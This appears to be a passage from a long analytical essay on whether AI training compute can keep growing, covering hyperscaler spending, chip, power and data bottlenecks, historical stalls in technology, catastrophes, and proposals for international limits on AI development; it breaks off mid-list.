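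Companies that spend more than they earn must draw on savings or raise outside money. Even Microsoft has issued bonds, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) concludes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centre investment has become too large for company balance sheets alone, so its pace now depends on what financial markets expect AI to earn. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which it would owe even if demand were lower than expected.

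### Is it a bubble?

That depends on whether AI can earn back the money before the equipment loses its value. Google assumes that its servers last six years, and servers and networking equipment make up about 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending. If the other three companies divide their spending in the same way, the servers and networking equipment that the four buy in 2026 will lose about $80 billion in value a year. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI revenue was running at just over $37 billion a year in the spring. Returns on invested capital have fallen at all four companies, according to *海外云厂商AI投入加速 云业务收入超预期* (中财网, 2026), though the analysts it cites regard this as the normal effect of investing ahead of revenue.

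Rapid progress in hardware adds to the risk. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, a chip bought six years from now will do eleven times as much calculation per dollar as one bought today. Anyone still renting out the old chips will have to match the prices charged by owners of the new ones.

The best argument against a bubble is that customers want more computing than cloud companies can supply. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 103 per cent at Google's cloud business, 48 per cent at Microsoft's and 39 per cent at Amazon's, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026). Customers have placed orders as far ahead as 2028. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Amazon told investors, "We can fund this plan", and expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent in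 each of the next two years.

These figures suggest that people want the product, but they are weaker evidence that it is profitable. Meta admits that Muse, its AI agent, is very expensive to run, and expects it to become profitable only after a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency and a large increase in revenue. Companies could be right about demand and still have paid too much to meet it. The premise depends on how long spending can keep rising, because growth in training compute would slow if spending levelled off, even if no company went bankrupt.

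Many analysts expect capital spending by the largest technology companies to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Bank of America is more optimistic. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* reports the bank's forecast that all data centre spending will grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, or 45 per cent a year. The largest technology companies have raised their spending plans by about $90 billion since January, so a forecast of no growth after 2027 may well turn out too low.

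Even an unbroken boom could not keep up the present growth in the cost of a training run for long. At 3.5-fold a year, the time it takes for $1 billion to become $1 trillion is

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 5.5 years

If the trend is extrapolated from Grok 4, the most expensive training run would have cost $1 billion early in 2026 and would cost $1 trillion in the summer of 2031. That single run would cost about as much as analysts expect the largest technology companies to invest in total in 2030. At Epoch AI's lower estimate of 2.4-fold annual growth, this thousandfold increase would take almost eight years.

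According to the 2024 study, the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages, so a system that could do much of this work might justify trillions of dollars in investment. But if the cost of a training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $1 trillion to $60 trillion, equal to all those wages, in a little over three years. Training budgets therefore have to grow more slowly by the early 2030s, however valuable AI turns out to be.

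### Chips and memory

The supply of chips limits how much computing money can buy. Manufacturers make an AI chip by mounting a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on the same base, a step known as advanced packaging. In 2024 packaging and memory limited production more than the supply of processors did. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's H100s would use only about 5 per cent of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2024. TSMC was increasing its packaging capacity that year from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month to about 34,000, and planned further growth of 60 per cent a year until 2026.

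The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) still lists packaging and memory among the bottlenecks. When Epoch AI wrote, memory makers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory output until 2026, and they were converting factories that made ordinary memory to meet part of the demand. A new shortage has since developed, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

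*The IEA Weighs in* reports that buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory and that manufacturers are wary of building much new capacity in the short term. Their caution is reasonable, because a factory takes years to earn back its cost and the owner will still have it if the boom ends. But it also prolongs the shortage, which raises prices. Meta cited more expensive components when it increased its spending plans in the spring, so part of the growth in capital spending has bought no extra computing power.

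In time the processors will become a constraint as well. The rise of 2.5-fold a year in computing power sold, divided by the 44 per cent improvement in each chip, implies that production has grown by about 74 per cent a year. Epoch AI expected TSMC's output of its most advanced wafers to grow by only 5 to 20 per cent a year. If AI chips took 5 per cent of that output in 2024 and both trends continued, they would take all of it by about 2031. From then on, AI could have more chips only as fast as TSMC and its rivals built factories, even if Apple and every other customer gave up its place. (A war over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, could cut supply much sooner and much more sharply.)

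### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average load of 55 gigawatts. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. That is growth of 16 per cent a year, close to the 15 per cent that Epoch AI assumed for the United States in 2024.

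A thousand terawatt-hours would be only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Generating that much is less of a problem than delivering it to the right places in time. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites the IEA's count of 93 large AI sites under construction, which together will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. In some regions, announced data centres would draw more power than all other users of the local grid do at peak. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long.

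Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. Epoch AI found in 2024 that they could afford this, because gas plants would have added only about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips, rising to perhaps 40 per cent by 2030. It also found that companies could build the plants in under two years. But buyers ordered 70 per cent more gas turbines in 2025 than the year before, and a new order now takes five years to arrive. Transformers take two to three years. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation for data centres but are building only 5.6. Epoch AI was right to expect power to be one of the first things to run short, but it underestimated how quickly gas turbines, the easiest remedy, would sell out.

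There should still be enough power for any single training run. In a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The IEA projects 120 gigawatts of new data centre capacity by then, more than three quarters of it for AI, so even a 16-gigawatt run would need less than a fifth of the new capacity. There may be no single site able to supply 16 gigawatts, but developers can split a run between several sites, and the data links between them cost little compared with the chips.

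The projection is much less compatible with recent growth in AI computing as a whole. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If chips become 28 per cent more efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed, that electricity will support ten times as much computing. Efficiency may have improved faster than that recently, since these data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 and the computing power of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Even if efficiency kept improving at the rate those two figures imply, computing would grow less than 50-fold by 2030, compared with nearly 100-fold if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

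Either the IEA's projection is too low or growth in computing power will slow to a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 a year. The IEA says bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but it thinks faster growth will be more feasible after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

### Training data

Text is the only one of these inputs that developers have mostly had for nothing. In 2024 the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held roughly 500 trillion after the removal of duplicates. To see how large a run that would support, take two rules of thumb. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and a model trained in the way DeepMind recommended with Chinchilla sees about 20 tokens per parameter. Together they give

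training compute ≈ 0.3 × (number of tokens)²

With 500 trillion tokens, the result is 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would reach that level in the second half of 2028 if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

This date is uncertain because the compute limit scales with the square of the amount of data. Developers discard most web text because its quality is too low. If they keep a fifth of it, the limit falls to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the trend should already have passed in 2026. If they then train on the remaining text ten times, and every pass is as useful as the first, the limit rises to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's reasoning. Because of these uncertainties, Epoch AI gave a very wide range for data, the widest of the four.

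Developers can also have models write training data. A model's output can improve its successor because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model can write a thousand programs, run them all, and keep the few that pass their tests, so the next model trains on better work than the first one usually produces. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough good data this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. That would double the compute needed, which amounts to a delay of about five months when compute grows fivefold a year.

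The estimate is speculative. When Epoch AI made it, nobody had shown that synthetic data could replace human text in pretraining a frontier model. Models that learn too much from other models' output can get worse. If the checks are unreliable, producing more candidates eventually stops raising the quality of those that pass.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model tasks and reward it for success, needs even less human writing. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to surpass the best human players of board games by playing only against itself. Language models trained this way are limited instead by the supply of tasks whose results a computer can check. Mathematics and programming offer an almost unlimited number, and AI's results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 show no sign of a shortage. Checking is slower and less certain where success depends on a clinical trial or on years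 of trading. A shortage of human text is therefore more likely to make progress uneven across fields, and somewhat more expensive, than to stop it.

### When one run would need every chip

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips to run them on. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, the largest run takes twice as large a share of the supply each year. A run that starts at 5 per cent would need the whole supply after

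log₂ (100 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.3 years

A starting point of 5 per cent may be too high. Epoch AI estimated that at the beginning of 2024 the world's AI chips had the computing power of 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year since, it is now equivalent to 20 to 50 million H100s, and Colossus 2, the largest data centre, holds 3 to 7 per cent of it. A run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for a year would therefore use about 5 per cent of what the world's AI chips could do in that time. Actual runs are smaller and shorter, and the largest may use nearer 1 per cent.

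The limit will bind well before 100 per cent, because no company owns all the chips or can spare all of its own. AI companies divide their power about equally between training, experiments and serving users, according to Epoch AI, whose 2024 study put the share of the world's chips available to the largest run at about a quarter. Counting from December 2026, the dates are:

| Largest run's share of supply now | Reaches a quarter | Reaches the whole |
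|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Mid-2031 | Mid-2033 |
| 5 per cent | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |

A fivefold error in the starting share moves the date by only about two years. Fivefold growth in training compute should therefore end between 2029 and 2031, around when training runs become prohibitively expensive. Latency would also begin to matter around then, because a run on the present trend would reach the low end of Epoch AI's range for the latency limit in late 2030.

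After that, the largest runs can grow only as fast as the supply of computing power, which is likely to be growing more slowly by then. The 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold combines 1.49-fold growth in computing power per dollar with about 1.7-fold growth in spending. If spending levels off after 2027, as analysts expect, growth will fall to 1.49-fold a year, and perhaps to 1.25-fold once the one-off gains in chip design run out. Bank of America's forecast would instead mean growth of about 2.2-fold a year until 2028, which is also the most that the IEA's electricity projection seems to allow.

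Progress would still continue. Developers could use the chips already installed for better experiments or longer reasoning. But at 1.5-fold a year, an increase in training compute that now takes one year would take four, and software progress would probably slow too. Forecasts of when machines will surpass people move later if growth slows this much. The strong form of the premise is thus unlikely to hold for training compute much beyond 2030. The middle form needs far less than fivefold annual growth, since training compute growing 1.5-fold a year would still increase almost 60-fold in a decade.

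## Past cases of stalled and interrupted technologies

Slower growth after 2030 would be consistent with Harris's view that only the ruin of civilisation could stop progress permanently. Most real interruptions fit neither of his two scenarios, in which progress either stops permanently or continues. Some delay a technology by months or a few years, and the old trend then resumes. Others stall it for decades, even though people still know roughly how to do the work. In rare cases, a society loses a skill permanently.

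Past cases can show that an interruption is possible and how it came about, but not how often interruptions happen, because historians pick out the dramatic cases and nobody has a full list of technologies that might have stalled. The record also can't include a permanent end to global civilisation, since nobody would then be here to build AI.

### Computing through depression and war

In 1932, at the bottom of the Great Depression, worldwide purchases of office machines were down 60 per cent, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. These machines, such as typewriters and adding machines, did much of the work that computers do now. National Cash Register cut its workforce from 8,600 to 3,500, and its sales in 1938 were still a quarter below their 1928 level.

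IBM's sales roughly doubled over the same decade. It leased its machines, so customers kept paying rent, and they kept buying its punched cards, which brought in 30 per cent of its revenue. Its president, Thomas Watson, used this income to keep the factories running and stockpile machines nobody had ordered. When the American government set up Social Security in 1935, only IBM had enough machines in stock. The Computer History Museum credits Watson's optimism, but according to the column, his rivals could not have afforded to do the same.

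But sales are a poor guide to technical progress. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argues that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He measures output per combined unit of labour and capital, and compares two years near the top of a business cycle to limit distortion from unemployment. On this measure, productivity grew by 2.27 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent in the booming 1920s.

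The American record gives mixed support to the common claim that war speeds up technology. According to Field, output per hour outside the munitions industries fell in 1942 and 1943, as the war took away skilled workers and investment. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944.

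Computing was an exception, because armies would pay heavily for faster ballistics tables and codebreaking. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that the typical machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as that of 1900–39 but cut the cost of calculation only by a factor of 3.6. The data can't show whether the Depression slowed computing, because they treat 1900–39 as a single period and Nordhaus considers only 12 of the pre-war records reasonably reliable.

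The post-war data are much better. The table converts his estimates into yearly falls in the cost of computing and shows them next to the industry recessions that the column lists.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Recession in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 36% | — |
| 1955–65 | 35% | — |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1969 |
| 1975–85 | 19% | — |
| 1985–95 | 52% | Mid-1980s |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 2001 |

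Each recession came about five years after a new kind of computing took off, when suppliers had built too much. If the present boom began with ChatGPT in November 2022, the same interval would lead to a shake-out in late 2027, though three recessions are a weak basis for a forecast. Computing costs kept falling quickly through the crash of 2001, and they fell fastest in the decade that began with the mid-1980s shake-out. They fell most slowly in a decade with none of these recessions. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when that slowdown began or what caused it, but it shows that progress can slow without an obvious disaster.

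### Floods and the chip shortage

In October 2011, floods covered industrial estates north of Bangkok. Thailand assembled about 40 per cent of the world's hard drives at the time, and the market researcher IDC estimated that the floods disrupted at least a quarter of world production. *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012) reported that shipments fell by 29 per cent in the last three months of the year and the average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66.

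Hard-drive output recovered quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes how Western Digital sent divers to retrieve submerged equipment from its plant and restored about 80 per cent of the damaged machinery. The first new drive left the line 46 days after the flood, and the plant was back to normal a couple of months later. But analysts expected prices to take until 2014 to return to normal, partly because mergers had left two companies with 85 per cent of the market. Those companies' profit margins rose from about 20 per cent to 30 per cent.

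A price rise of that size would delay AI only briefly. If performance per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, a 29 per cent increase in price undoes about eight months of progress.

The chip shortage of 2020–22 lasted longer and affected more industries. Carmakers cancelled their chip orders when the pandemic began, and people working from home bought more computers. When car sales recovered, the chip factories had no spare capacity. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce vehicle production by 7.7 million in 2021. American used-car prices rose by about 40 per cent in the year to January 2022, and gamers often paid twice the list price for a graphics card.

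Manufacturers still shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips in 2021, and the shortage arose because demand grew faster than output. It hardly affected the most advanced chips. TSMC began volume production of its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022, and Nvidia released the H100 between the two. The present memory shortage is also raising costs while output keeps growing.

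### The Moon, Concorde and the AI winters

Twelve people walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has done so since. The American government wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and once it had, Congress no longer thought further landings were worth the cost. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975, and the agency cancelled its last three planned Moon missions.

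In Chalmers's terms this was disinclination, but it gradually became a loss of ability too, as factories closed and engineers retired. When a younger team at NASA took apart one of the programme's F-1 rocket engines around 2013, it found that the original builders had made adjustments by hand that were not in the drawings.

Supersonic travel is a better comparison for AI than the Moon landings, which had almost no paying customers. From 1976 to 2003 Concorde carried about 100 passengers at a time across the Atlantic in three and a half hours. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the price of oil had quadrupled two years before it entered service. The United States had also banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, so Concorde could fly few profitable routes. Airlines operated only 14 of the aircraft. A crash in 2000 and the slump in air travel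 after September 2001 ended the service.

New airliners fly no faster than those of 1970, but they burn about 40 per cent less fuel per passenger. Chips similarly gained more processors after clock speeds stopped rising. AI could develop the same way. If each larger model cost more than its extra abilities were worth to customers, developers would stop building larger models and work on making existing ones cheaper. A machine that could do most human jobs would be worth far more than a few hours saved on a flight, but developers have to pay for the intermediate models first.

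AI research has stalled twice, in periods known as AI winters. Before the first, in 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain withdrew most of its support. The American defence research agency, now called DARPA, cut its own funding at about the same time, after Congress had restricted it to work of military use and a speech recognition project had produced disappointing results. Funding remained scarce until about 1980.

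The second AI winter began around 1987. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases the rules did not quite cover. Many ran on specialised computers that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ordinary workstations eventually matched the speed of these machines for much less, which helped to destroy the AI hardware industry of the time.

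Failed promises caused both AI winters, and the state of hardware had little effect on their timing. The first winter overlapped with the post-war decade in which computing costs fell most slowly, and the second with the one in which they fell fastest. Cheaper hardware did help AI recover. By Nordhaus's estimates, the cost of computing fell about 15,000-fold between 1975 and 1995, and the few researchers who kept working on neural networks needed a great deal of computing power.

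Today's AI companies have large revenues, unlike the laboratories of 1973. But a handful of companies pay for most of the data centres, so funding could again fall quickly if a few boards and their investors changed their minds.

### Tasmania and the loss of skills

The best-known example of a society losing technology comes from Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

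Tasmanians once made bone tools. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich blames the small number of people who could learn from each other. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies usually fall short by an amount *α*, but they vary, with a spread *β*, and a few lucky learners surpass their teacher. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

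−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

The best copy is likely to be better when there are more learners, so skill improves only if the number of learners, *N*, is larger than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If a skill is so hard that *α* is eight times *β*, it needs about 1,700 learners. It would improve among 4,000 people and decay among 800, which is roughly how many learners Henrich thinks Tasmania had. If *α* is only seven times *β*, about 600 learners are enough, and the skill would survive in both populations.

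If this applied to modern industry, a large fall in population would first threaten the most complex techniques, such as chipmaking. But books and precise machine tools make copying much more accurate than it was in Tasmania, which lowers *α* and the number of people needed to maintain a complex technique.

The model is also disputed. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Tasmanians made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They kept the harder skills of weaving baskets and building bark canoes, although the model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first. Henrich's longer list of losses includes fishing, but he acknowledges a suggestion that the ancient fish bones came from the stomachs of seals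 rather than from fishing.

Evidence from elsewhere is mostly unfavourable too. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, and six of them found no effect of population. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper plane designs improved when participants could each learn from one earlier plane, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because people could not remember that many. Results from groups this small are weak evidence about a population of thousands. The mathematics has held up better, since Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's model largely survived changes to its assumptions.

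The rival explanation is that Tasmanians no longer needed the tools. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read, 2006) argues that their equipment was sufficient and that skills more likely disappeared because people changed how they obtained food. This is hard to reconcile with Henrich's comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego. Fuegians lived in a similar but colder climate and hunted similar animals, yet they used bows, nets, barbed harpoons and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as Tasmanians and exchanged ideas with larger groups to the north.

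Whichever explanation is right, Tasmania's isolated society gave up bone tools for thousands of years without any catastrophe. This does not contradict Harris, because his claim was about civilisation as a whole rather than single societies, and people elsewhere never stopped making bone tools. For AI, the equivalent of Tasmania's isolation would be a world in which only one place could make the necessary machines.

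### Taiwan and the Netherlands

Advanced chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the island had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors. They also estimated that replacing all of its contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion.

Time would be a bigger obstacle than the money, which is half of what four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. That took more than four years in peacetime, with experienced engineers from Taiwan and intact supply chains. After a war over Taiwan, the builders might have neither, so three years looks optimistic.

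Lithography is even more concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. It took about two decades to develop them for volume production and now ships roughly 50 a year. Only one company, Zeiss in Germany, makes the mirrors. If ASML's main factory burned down, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could get spare parts, but they could hardly expand production. A team that had to start again without ASML's staff might need ten years or more, though knowing that the method works would help it avoid many dead ends.

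Thailand's experience suggests that companies will not remove this risk by themselves. IEEE Spectrum found that Western Digital moved a little production to Malaysia after the flood but kept the rest where it was, protected by a three-metre wall, because having its suppliers close by saved so much money. The recovery also depended on the workers being unharmed, most of the equipment being repairable, and customers being willing to pay more. A war could destroy those conditions.

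A halt of five or ten years in advanced chipmaking would make the strong form of the premise false. Developers could keep using installed chips and look for better algorithms, but chips wear out, and software progress slows without growing compute. The middle form would probably still hold over several decades, because other countries already have engineers who know much of the process and every major government would want production restored.

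### Nuclear war, pandemics and recovery

The disasters on Harris's list could do much more damage. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other researchers think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine much milder. Pandemics don't damage factories, and chips kept improving while Covid-19 killed millions. But a disease with a far higher death rate could leave too few people to run the power grid or the chip factories.

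How likely is it that people would never recover? In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various disasters will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse within the next century:

| Disaster | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |

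These estimates are personal judgements. The largest is the hardest to check, because nobody has caused a global catastrophe with an engineered disease. If the estimates are about right, the disasters Harris named have a 3 to 4 per cent chance of ending progress for good this century, and nearly all of that risk comes from engineered pandemics.

Ord's figure for nuclear war is low partly because he expects survivors to rebuild. The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), even for a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people. Recoveries from regional disasters give some support to this view. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and within about a hundred years Europe had the printing press. Hiroshima passed its pre-war population about thirteen years after the atomic bomb. However, survivors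 of both disasters could rely on help and trade from unaffected places, which would not exist after a global collapse.

If nine out of ten people died, about 800 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. The first microprocessor came a little over two centuries after that date. Survivors might rebuild faster because they would have libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that computers are possible. But earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, which worried MacAskill. Without cheap fuel, a second industrial revolution could be slower than the first. If recovery came within a century or two, the weak form of the premise would still hold, but the middle form would be false for everyone alive today.

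## Deliberate limits on AI development

A disaster could stop AI research, but governments or companies could also choose to stop it. Chalmers called such choices motivational defeaters and thought they were the most likely reason superintelligence would not arrive. Harris thought that people want intelligence too much to hold back. People have left several valuable technologies alone for decades, which gives Chalmers's view some support. But it is much less clear that every country could do the same with AI for long enough to defeat even the weak form of the premise.

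### Four cases of restraint

Human reproductive cloning is the clearest example of a technology that has been successfully limited. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb to result from 277 cloned embryos. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, although the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration. Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is probably no longer technical. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. Few people want to clone a human, and anyone who tried would risk a dead or disabled baby.

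Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and by the end of 2025 no other scientist had announced an edited baby. But this restraint may be temporary, because more parents might want healthier children than want clones, and in 2025 investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company researching how to make embryo editing safe.

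Nuclear-armed states set off 178 test explosions in 1962 alone. The next year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground, partly because fallout had alarmed the public. A 1996 treaty bans underground tests too, but it has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, North Korea was the only country to test nuclear weapons openly up to 2025. Seismometers around the world would detect all but the smallest explosions. Weapons research continued, however. American laboratories replaced tests with simulations and bought some of the world's fastest supercomputers to run them, so this ban helped advance computing.

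Biological weapons are the worst precedent. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans development and stockpiling but has no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. That programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

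| Activity | Demand | Can outsiders detect a violation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Very low | Only if someone reveals it | No credible violation |
| Germline editing | Moderate, perhaps growing | Only if someone reveals it | One man's known violation |
| Nuclear tests | High at first, lower once simulations improved | Yes, from thousands of kilometres away | Few tests since 1996 |
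| Biological weapons | Low in the United States, high in the Soviet Union | Hardly | A huge secret violation lasting about two decades |

### How common is restraint?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people make real choices about technology because the economic forces behind it are weaker than most of us assume. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Her other examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Many countries also avoid human genetic engineering without an explicit agreement, though she thinks it would make them more competitive.

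Grace adds that self-interest may be enough to stop people from building a superintelligence, just as people avoid eating sand because hardly anyone would gain by it. If a superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, there is no strong economic incentive to build one. But self-interest restrains builders only if they believe in the danger and think that holding back would avert it. The heads of several AI companies have warned of human extinction for years and kept building, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined them because others would build the technology anyway.

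The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks at military technology, where competition should be fiercest. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint. He argues that we underestimate how common it is because people remember the weapons that states built and largely forget the rest.

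Maas is probably right about that bias, but a list of abandoned projects can also overstate restraint. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. He admits that motives are often hard to establish. Nine countries also have nuclear weapons, even though others gave up their programmes. A ban on superintelligence would have to be more effective than nuclear restraint has been, since a single successful project would defeat it.

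### Which of these conditions AI meets

Restraint has lasted best where few people wanted the technology, where others could see a violation, or where few suppliers controlled what a violator needed. AI clearly does not meet the first condition. Maas observes that states found it easier to drop projects whose benefits were distant and uncertain and which yielded no profitable products along the way, whereas AI companies sell their intermediate models. He also lists public aversion as a reason for restraint, though he thought in 2022 that it was absent or weaker for AI. That has changed, at least in the United States, where data centres had become unpopular by the autumn of 2026 and members of Congress thought cracking down on AI would win votes.

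Violations of limits on AI development are partly visible, because a frontier training run needs a data centre that satellites can photograph. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving an old one, and developers can split a run between many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for secret buildings.

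Tracking advanced chips is feasible because so few companies can make them, just as governments can track nuclear weapons programs by watching the supply of enriched uranium and plutonium. AI software is harder to track, as pathogens are, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy and a better training method might fit in a short document.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), Silicon Valley did not heed the request. In October 2025 the institute went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"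 (quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). More than 50,000 people had signed by then. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

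The most detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its main provisions are:

- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took
- approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
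- inspection of every site with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s
- a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify
- penalties that start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project

People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling such systems. According to the draft, this could take decades.

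Industry leaders proposed something milder in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier models. Within hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out the international agreements that Amodei suggested, from the easiest to the hardest:

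1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
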